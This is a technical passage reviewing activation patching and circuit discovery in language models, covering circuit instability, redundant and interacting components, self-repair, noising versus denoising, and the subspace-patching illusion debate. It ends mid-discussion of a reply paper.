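Researchers normally publish one circuit from one set of prompts. Méloux and colleagues treated such a circuit as a statistical estimate and tested how much it would change with different data. They drew 100 new datasets by sampling from the original prompts with replacement, then searched for a circuit using each one. They compared the circuits by their overlap, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits.

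Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56 when the prompts were resampled with replacement and about 0.8 when they were newly generated or paraphrased. Resampling may have produced less overlap, even though it adds no new prompts, partly because it leaves out about a third of the original prompts and repeats others, so there are fewer distinct examples.

Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two circuits for the later-year task had an overlap of only 0.09, although the same family of gradient methods had found both. Each gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better. Some overlaps on the IOI task were equally low, but they are weak evidence about how stable an accurate circuit would be, because the IOI circuits involved had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer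 from the model on at least 69% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the amount of noise used to corrupt the prompts for GPT-2 small, and the circuits they found changed with it. They point out that their overlap measure counts every edge equally, so the circuits could share a stable core even if their less important edges change.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

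Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for such a core. They used a task in which the model sees a sequence like "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They made four sets of sequences with words from different frequency bands, from rare to very common, and a fifth set that followed natural word frequencies. They ran ACDC three times on each set in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

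In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37. Two circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39, so most of the difference between bands came from rerunning the search. The low overlap between bands therefore does not show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

To test what the differing edges do, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five sets and added those that appeared in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other sets between 81% and 97% as much as on their own, whereas edges that handled, say, rare words should have helped mainly on rare words. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five sets recovered almost all of the full circuit's accuracy in the four larger models.

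They also patched activations from one band into another without using the circuits. In the four larger models, the output followed the source at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the source and base came from the same band.

In one apparent exception, the largest model's circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while its circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rarer words. The rarer bands' circuits were also larger and contained most of the edges in the common bands' circuits, which probably explains the gap. On a second task, matching a verb to its subject, the rarer bands' circuits weren't consistently larger, and the gap was reversed in four of the five models.

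A finding of no difference is convincing only if the circuit-finding method could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the method on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on the first token: copy a word from earlier in the prompt, or give an answer memorised in training. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. The circuit-finding method then found circuits that overlapped by 0.21 between rules and 0.79 within a rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

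These results show that a difference in edges isn't enough evidence for a difference in mechanism, though some differences in edges may still reflect different mechanisms. Changing word frequency is mild compared with changing sentence structure. The circuits also don't record at which token an edge matters, so the experiment could miss mechanisms that use the same edges at different tokens.

The way researchers test a circuit can also hide these problems. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit includes any of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the shared edges by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

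### What a report needs to state

Someone who wants to repeat a patching experiment, or compare it with another, needs to know:

- both sets of prompts, which tokens differ between them, and which prompts the researchers left out, such as those the model got wrong;
- whether they patched clean activations into the corrupted run or the reverse, since the two can rank components differently;
- what they patched (heads, layers or edges), at which tokens, and how many at once;
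- where the replacement activations came from, including the number of prompts behind any average or the amount of any noise;
- the exact formula for the score, including the order of averaging;
- whether they ran the patches or estimated them from gradients, and what threshold they used to select components;
- how much the score varies between prompts, and how much the circuit varies between repeated searches.

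For circuits, Méloux and colleagues suggest using at least 100 resampled datasets and requiring an average overlap above 0.8, though they call this threshold tentative. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three separate searches, keeping only the edges that most of them find, and testing each circuit on the prompts used to find the others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should also run their analysis on a suitable comparison, such as a copy of the network with random weights, to see whether the analysis produces an equally good explanation where there is nothing to explain.

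### Which findings survived

Some findings hold across all these variations. Zhang and Nanda detected heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7 with every combination of corruption and metric in their main IOI experiment. The name movers appeared less reliably there, but all three appeared in five of six combinations once the first two names changed. In a small model that completes Python documentation, heads 3.0 and 3.6, which earlier work had identified as the heads that move the answer into place, stood out every time.

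The exact boundaries of a circuit are much less certain. The IOI circuit outperforms random circuits many times its size, but its 87% faithfulness is specific to one way of testing it, and some of its edges are unnecessary.

The peak in the middle MLP layers during factual recall also depends heavily on the method. It is weak when experimenters restore one layer at a time, and weaker when they replace the subject than when they add noise. The original experiment added noise and restored many layers together, which explains much of the peak's sharpness. The middle MLP layers may still contribute to recalling facts.

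## Redundant and interacting components

The effect of patching a single component is a poor measure of what that component does if another component can do the same job, or if the patched component only works together with another. The patch changes one component and leaves the rest of the model as it was, so its effect also depends on the state of the rest. For example, restoring one MLP layer at a time in GPT-2 XL gives only a weak peak for factual recall, but the individual layers may still be important.

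### Circuits with two parts

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with three components, A, B and C. A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. Suppose that A and B are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and that the model gives the right answer when C is on.

If C activates only when A and B are both active (C = A AND B), denoising A alone has no effect on the output, because B is still off in the corrupted run and so C stays off. Noising A turns C off, and the model no longer produces the correct answer. The same holds for B, so noising identifies all three components, while denoising them one at a time identifies only C.

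If C needs just one input (C = A OR B), the results reverse. Noising A or B alone does nothing because the other keeps C on, while denoising either one switches C on. Denoising therefore finds all three components, and noising finds only C.

So a component may matter even when patching it has no effect. Another component may have supplied the same signal after noising, or the patched component may depend on one that was still corrupted after denoising.

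Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, the ADDER, where the two inputs contribute separately and both kinds of patch find them. They point out that most automated searches for circuits rely on noising, so these searches go wrong at OR gates. If a search removes connections one by one and starts with A, the answer doesn't change, so the search discards A. Removing B then breaks the answer, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. This is one reason repeated searches can return different circuits. A ranking based on gradients misses both A and B, because a small change to either has no effect while the other is on.

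One remedy is to search by both noising and denoising and compare the results. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the two searches are equally strict, since otherwise some ADDER connections are misclassified as AND or OR.

A faithfulness score won't show that a circuit is missing half of an OR gate. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them, so either circuit alone matches the model perfectly. The omission shows up only when an experimenter removes the known circuit and the model still works, which is why Wang and colleagues also tested for completeness.

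### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have known about the OR problem for decades and call it overdetermination. On the counterfactual theory, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so the theory counts neither as a cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies this standard objection to neural networks, arguing that ablating one component at a time will systematically miss such causes, and may hide some kinds of feature more than others if models store those kinds redundantly.

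In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it only if she had missed. Mueller classes the backup heads in the IOI circuit as preempted causes. These are harder to find than the inputs of an OR gate. For example, a backup B might come on only when the prompt requires the behaviour and the main component A is off. In the clean run, B is off because A is on. In the corrupted run, B is off because the prompt doesn't require the behaviour. Noising and denoising B both replace "off" with "off", so neither has any effect. Noising A alone doesn't change the answer either, because B then comes on. An experimenter would see B's role only by removing A first and then B.

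Mueller notes, however, that as of 2024 researchers had documented preemption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up at least partly, so each component keeps some measurable effect.

A component can also matter without changing the output because causal dependence doesn't always carry along a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived with no boulder. Mueller found an example of this problem in Pythia-70M, a small open model. Earlier researchers had identified a feature in its attention layers that helps continue numbered lists, but their circuit included nothing that fed into it, because they had kept only components that affected the final answer. Mueller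 repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the target and found a chain of earlier features, which detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, they knocked out all three together. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching with those three heads knocked out then showed other heads acting directly on the output, and they labelled the eight strongest as backups. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mainly copy the wrong name.

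McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same phenomenon in a larger model, the 32-layer Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the top answer's logit when nothing else changes. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

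Later layers were compensating for the ablated ones. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly contributes 1.0 would seem to contribute about 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda note that an effect of this size is usually still large enough to notice.

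Researchers cannot apply the 70% figure as a correction elsewhere. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablates single heads in several model families on ordinary text from the models' training data. It defines self-repair as the difference between the expected and actual drop in the right token's logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount for a single head varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

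### What causes self-repair

Chinchilla 7B shows strong self-repair even though its developers trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout contributes to self-repair because it might favor networks with backup components.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to the final normalization, in which a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes the divisor 2% smaller. The remaining 14.5 grows by about 0.3, so the logit falls by only about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets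 30% of a typical head's direct effect. The rescaling also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing its output with one from another text shrank the divisor on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, while replacing it with zeros shrank the divisor on all of them.

Some neurons partly cancel what earlier heads write. Removing a head also removes this cancellation, which looks like repair. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neuron responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

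Rescaling and cancelling both happen in the undamaged model, so neither requires a backup that switches on after a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent repair is of this kind. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps towards the values they take on the opposite statement, rather than deleting the neurons. A backup should do nothing at first and then respond, while a component that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion to how much of the signal is missing.

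Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads also responded roughly in proportion, and all seven opposed the signal. The response was smooth across the intermediate steps, but a gentle curve might fit it as well as a straight line. The four larger models also performed only one task, and the researchers picked components whose weights already connected them to words such as "true" and "false".

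Other evidence suggests that release from opposition is only part of the explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed ten heads involved in retrieving information, one at a time. By the tenth removal, the heads that suppress the answer had almost completely stopped doing so, but the backup heads' contribution had also grown. Cutting only the direct links from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce that growth, so it must have a less direct cause.

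If a later neuron always cancels 70% of what a head writes, the head's net effect on the answer is 30% of its direct effect, and an ablation measures that net effect correctly. If a spare head takes over when the original is ablated, however, the ablation understates how much the intact model relies on the original.

### Searching for dormant backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search for backups that follows from the preemption example. The experimenter starts with a set of known components, such as the three name movers, and measures twice how much ablating each of the remaining heads matters, once with the known set in place and once with it removed. The heads whose effect grows the most when the set is removed are the likely backups. The paper proves that the second measurement is sometimes necessary, because a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant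 component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model.

In an IOI experiment with GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the removal, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

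The search ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Its accuracy fell to 40%, worse than guessing, when Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The search was also much weaker on other groups of heads and a second task. Its scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

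### What noising and denoising measure

The AND and OR examples are extreme cases of a general difference between the two directions of patching. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out what each one measures, using causal mediation analysis, the framework that Vig and colleagues brought to language models. Their analysis needs the score, such as the logit difference, from four runs:

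- Y(clean), the clean prompt with no patch;
- Y(corrupted), the corrupted prompt with no patch;
- Y(denoised), the corrupted prompt with one component's clean activation;
- Y(noised), the clean prompt with that component's corrupted activation.

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), which is the effect of the component's clean activation when everything around it is corrupted. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), which is the effect of the same activation when everything around it is clean. The difference between them is the interaction (INT):

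PIE = Y(denoised) − Y(corrupted)

NIE = Y(clean) − Y(noised)

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(clean) − Y(noised) − Y(denoised) + Y(corrupted)

The table shows the results of these formulas for component A when the output is A AND B, A OR B, or the sum A + B. Both A and B are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Output | Clean | Noised | Denoised | Corrupted | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
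| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rest of the clean run amplifies the component's effect when the interaction is positive and reduces it when the interaction is negative. The two experiments measure the same effect only when the interaction is zero.

The names can be confusing because Judea Pearl, who introduced the term "natural indirect effect" in a 2001 paper, used it for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. They follow a later convention from epidemiology because most patching studies now use noising. Comparing two papers therefore requires knowing which run supplied the background in each.

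### Why interactions are hard to avoid

In a transformer, no single component determines everything that later layers receive. The residual stream carries everything from earlier layers past the component, and the other heads in its layer add their outputs too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these routes around the component its bypass. A patch changes the component's output but leaves the bypass as the original prompt set it, and later layers process the two together.

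The interaction is provably no larger than the product of three quantities: how much the component's output differs between the two prompts, how much the bypass differs between them, and how much the rest of the model curves. Curvature here means how much the effect of a small change depends on the starting point. If the later layers only add their inputs together, there is no curvature and so no interaction, however different the prompts are. Attention, MLP layers and normalisation all introduce curvature.

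In a simple example, the later layers square the sum of what the component and the bypass supply. Both supply 0 in the corrupted run, while in the clean run the component supplies 1 and the bypass supplies 2. The clean score is 3² = 9, the denoised score is 1² = 1, the noised score is 2² = 4 and the corrupted score is 0. The PIE is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, the NIE is 9 − 4 = 5 and the interaction is 5 − 1 = 4, although the component's output changed by the same amount in both experiments.

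The bound implies that similar prompts should produce small interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all the attention heads in a model once by NIE and once by PIE, then measuring the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means complete agreement.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
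| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The subject-verb prompts differ in one word, which changes from singular to plural. Vig and colleagues also changed only one word, from "she" to "he", and found that the two directions gave similar results for attention heads. The low figures need careful interpretation, because this kind of correlation weights the order of heads that hardly matter as heavily as the order of the most important ones.

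Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. Of 129 such models, 99 had no measurable interaction between components. Compiled models keep each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the effects of different components mostly add. A method that performs perfectly on these models may still fail on a trained language model.

### Interactions in the IOI circuit

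Vaidyanathan and colleagues then measured every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The table shows some of the heads Wang and colleagues had identified, ranked from 1 (most helpful) to 144 (most harmful) among all the heads in the model.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
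| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

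Head 9.9 has the largest effect of any head when denoised, but noising it lowers performance by only 0.294. Noising head 9.6, one of the three main name movers, improves the model's answer, so an experimenter who used only noising would class it among the most harmful heads in the model.

The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring induction head 5.5 in a corrupted run does almost nothing, because the heads that would use its signal also depend on other heads that are still processing three unrelated names. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the score by more than a point.

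The noising and denoising rankings each miss a different part of the circuit. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token groups contain nine heads in total. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one does under denoising. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4 and 12 under denoising, but between 15 and 128 under noising.

Using more similar prompts reduces the disagreement but doesn't solve the problem. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the rankings nearly match, but noising leaves all four induction heads out of its top 26 because both prompts contain a repeated name.

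### Removing several components at once

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then use the scores to choose a set. For two components A and B, the effect of noising both is

NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT, the cross-interaction, is the change in A's effect once B is already corrupted. Its sign is the reverse of INT's. With an AND gate, noising A or B costs 1 and noising both still costs 1, so xINT is −1. With an OR gate, noising one costs nothing and noising both costs 1, so xINT is +1. A larger set has such a term for every pair, every group of three, and so on, so single scores can't predict what happens when an experimenter removes the whole set.

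For example, two of the MLP layers that help GPT-2 small complete a later year partly compensate for each other. Ablating MLP layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, which adds up to 0.891, but ablating both together lowered it by 1.107. Ablating either layer alone still had a visible effect, as Mueller expected of most redundant components.

Interactions between components can also make a large removal less harmful than a small one. Noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising all the heads was less harmful on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Noising the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already noised. Shi and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they removed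 connections instead of heads.

### Whether to remove the interaction or report it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against simply ranking components by PIE, because the PIE leaves out the interaction. The heads that detect the repeated name are essential to how GPT-2 small does the task, but they matter almost entirely because of what they enable other heads to do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend treating the interaction as a finding in its own right, as epidemiologists do. One study of a stomach infection, for example, found that alcohol raised the risk for younger people and lowered it for older people, a difference that a single average effect would hide.

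This is good advice, partly because it takes little compute. The clean and corrupted runs are the same for every head, so a full set of PIE, NIE and INT values for GPT-2 small takes 290 runs per pair of prompts, about twice as many as noising alone. A large interaction is also a reason not to treat a head's score as a fixed property of that head.

How much the interaction explains is less clear. In the IOI circuit, its sign tends to match a head's role, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues already knew the roles from Wang and colleagues' work. The same sign can also have different causes. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions. Corrupting an S-inhibition head makes the induction heads matter less, as in an AND gate. It also roughly halves the harm that the negative name mover 10.7 does, but this is a different relationship, and its cross-interaction has the opposite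 sign.

Negative interactions are also hard to interpret. Four backup heads that resemble name movers have them, which suggests that they duplicate the name movers' work, but removing the name movers barely changed the effect of three of them. The effect of head 11.2 changed most, although its interaction is close to zero. It hurts the model by 0.36 when the name movers are present and helps by 0.24 when they are removed.

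To find out which components depend on each other, an experimenter has to remove them in combination, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that measuring interactions may help to narrow this search but doesn't avoid it. The method of Gong and colleagues needs only two runs per candidate, but the experimenter must already know which components to remove first. The four-run formula can't be used to find this out in the hardest case, because a fully dormant backup has the same activation in the clean and corrupted runs, so its PIE, NIE and INT are all zero.

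## The dispute over patching a single direction

Patching can miss a dormant backup because its activation is the same in both runs. Patching a single direction can produce the opposite error, making a part of the model look important when it plays no role in the task. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this happens and argued that it is common. Several researchers who developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds such directions by training, accepted most of the mathematics but disputed what it means.

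### How two ineffective directions can combine

A patch along a direction can change the output only if two things are true. The two prompts must have different values along that direction, since otherwise there is nothing to copy. Moving the activation along the direction must also be able to affect the output. A direction that stores a variable the model uses has both properties, but a direction can also get them from two unrelated sources:

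- an inert direction, whose value differs between the prompts but has no effect on anything later in the model;
- a dormant direction, which would affect the output if its value changed, but whose value is nearly the same on all ordinary inputs.

Patching along the inert direction or the dormant direction alone doesn't change the answer, but patching along a mixture of the two can. The activations for the two prompts differ along the inert direction, so the patch moves the activation along the whole mixture, including the dormant direction.

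Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that only copies its input. It computes the hidden state (x, 0, x) from an input x, then multiplies the three numbers by the output weights 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, which gives x. The first number is inert because its weight is 0. The second is dormant because it is always 0, although its weight is 2. The third carries the input to the output.

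Suppose an experimenter copies part of the hidden state from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. If that part encodes the input, the output should change from 1 to 5.

| Copied from the run on 5 | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second numbers | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
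| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the source state (5, 0, 5) has a value of 5/√2 along the direction and the base state (1, 0, 1) has a value of 1/√2. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times the direction, which comes to (2, 2, 0). The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

This patch changes the output as successfully as copying the third number does. But it leaves the third number at 1, so it bypasses the route by which the input normally reaches the output. It works by setting the second number to 2, a value the network never produces by itself.

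An equal mixture of the two directions moves the state furthest along the dormant direction. If the mixture lies at an angle α to the inert direction, the patch moves the state along the dormant direction by cos α × sin α times the difference between the inputs. The factor cos α × sin α is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals one half. Here the difference is 4, so the second number moves by 2.

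The first two numbers resemble an MLP layer that has no role in a task, and the third resembles the residual stream carrying information past that layer. Copying both of the first two numbers leaves the output at 1, but copying only one direction within them changes it to 5.

### A check for the inert part

In a real MLP layer, an experimenter can calculate which directions are inert. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values, then multiplies them by a matrix W to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. Because W turns 3,072 numbers into 768, it must send at least 2,304 independent directions to zero. Changing the hidden values along any of these directions has no effect on the rest of the model.

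Any direction v therefore splits into two parts at right angles:

v = v_inert + v_active

where W v_inert = 0. If p_A and p_B are the source's and the base's values along v, the patch changes the layer's output by

(p_A − p_B) W v = (p_A − p_B) W v_active

The inert part no longer appears on the right-hand side, but it still contributes to p_A − p_B, so it helps determine how far the patch moves the active part.

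Makelov and colleagues use this split as a check that anyone with access to the weights can run:

1. Patch along v and record the effect.
2. Patch along v_active alone, rescaled to length 1. If the effect survives, that is evidence against an illusion. If it disappears, the patch depended on the inert part.
3. Patch the whole component for comparison.
4. Compare how well the values along each part separate the two kinds of prompt. In an illusion, the inert part should separate them much better.

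### The test on indirect object identification

Their main test uses the IOI task on GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use that signal. In earlier work by Wang and colleagues, this MLP seemed to contribute little.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the position signal at the last token, one in the hidden values of the layer-8 MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between pairs such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with the first two names swapped. A successful patch makes the model answer "John". The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template not seen in training.

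They measured success by the fractional decrease in the logit difference:

1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before)

A score of 0% means no change, and 100% means the patch removed the model's preference for "Mary". The model prefers "John" when the score is above 100%, and prefers "Mary" more strongly than before when it is below 0%. The last column shows how often the patched model answered with the wrong name.

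| Patched | Decrease in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its active part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its inert part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its active part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its inert part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

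The MLP results resemble those from the toy network. Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer, but copying one direction within it removes nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappears when the inert part of the direction is removed. Along the direction that influences the name movers, the MLP's output normally hardly differs between the two name orders, but it differs strongly after the patch.

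The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect without its inert part. The term "inert" is looser here, because the later layers together respond to every direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as active if it could affect the queries of the three name movers, which respond to 192 of the 768 dimensions. This definition is only an approximation, since the supposedly inert part still has an effect of 13.9%.

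Other evidence also supported the residual-stream direction. The direction that most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, calculated without training it to change the answer, had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction from DAS. Two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.03. The S-inhibition heads were also the only heads whose output along the DAS direction differed between the two name orders. So the heads that write to this direction and the heads that respond to it match the earlier circuit.

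Makelov and colleagues also checked whether a single direction was too small to capture what the MLP represents. They trained a 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP, and patching it reduced the logit difference by 62%. They then split each of the 100 directions into an inert and an active part and patched the 200-dimensional subspace they span. This larger subspace contains the original one, but patching it reduced the logit difference by only 17%. In the residual stream, the same procedure left the effect about as strong (a 190% reduction before the split and 200% after). Adding dimensions doesn't remove the problem if training can still combine inert and dormant parts.

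### Why it may be common

According to Makelov and colleagues, such a direction probably exists in any MLP layer between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that responds to that feature.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has a hidden direction that could write the feature to the layer's output. This is because the output matrix W turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs and has full rank, so some combination of hidden values can produce any chosen output. The layer can also contain an inert direction, which distinguishes the values of the feature but has no effect on the layer's output. An MLP layer receives the whole residual stream, so the feature affects its hidden values even if the layer makes no use of it. On ordinary web text, the inert part of the hidden activation largely preserved the geometry of the values entering the nonlinear step. A linear fit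 between the two explained at least about 80% of the variation in every layer except the first.

Neither ingredient requires the layer to have learned anything about the task. To test this, Makelov and colleagues made an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were about as large as those of the real layer 8. They trained a DAS direction in the random layer and added the effect of patching it to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference more than patching the direction in the real MLP had. DAS can therefore find a convincing direction in a layer because of the layer's position in the network, regardless of what its weights have learned.

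This is good evidence that the necessary conditions are common, but it doesn't show how often researchers have mistaken such directions for real ones. The 2023 experiments covered only IOI and factual recall.

### Patches and rank-one edits

Makelov and colleagues tested factual recall on 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They patched the MLP activation at the subject's last token along directions trained to change the model's answer, for instance from "Paris" to "Rome" as the location of the Eiffel Tower. These patches often succeeded, but patching only the active part of the direction, or the whole MLP activation, had almost no effect.

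These patches are closely related to ROME's rank-one edits, which replace an MLP's output matrix W with W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. If the hidden activation is h, the edit adds (b · h)a to the layer's output, while a patch along v adds (p_A − p_B)Wv. The two additions are equal if

a = (p_A − p_B)Wv and b · h = 1

Every patch that changes a fact therefore has a matching rank-one edit. The edit changes the weights permanently, so it also affects every other token, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the model's answers.

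In the toy network, W is the row of weights (0, 2, 1), h is (1, 0, 1) on the input 1, and a is 4. One suitable b is (1, 0, 0), which changes the weights to (4, 2, 1) and the output for the input 1 to 5. The edit works by putting a weight on the first entry of h, which previously had no effect on the output. Its success does not show that the first weight, which was 0, had stored the original answer.

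Converting an edit into a patch is harder, because a patch along a direction of length 1 can't always make a large enough change. Makelov and colleagues therefore used a more flexible version, x − (v · x)v, where v can have any length. This version closely matched ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. With the inert part of v removed, the patch raised the probability of the new answer by less than a thousandth of the maximum possible. This result partly follows from their procedure, which chose the inert part to respond to the same activations as b.

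The algebra may explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed even in layers where causal tracing finds little. A rank-one edit gives the layer a new way to detect the subject (b) and a new output to produce when it does (a). For the edit to work, the subject only has to be detectable in the layer's hidden values. The layer need not have stored the fact, or even used the information that b picks up. The illusion is to infer from a successful edit that the fact was stored there. Makelov and colleagues do not count the edit itself as an illusion, because an edit is supposed to change the model.

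### The objection that good directions fail too

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the check for inert parts can reject a good explanation. Their example is the third number in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the input.

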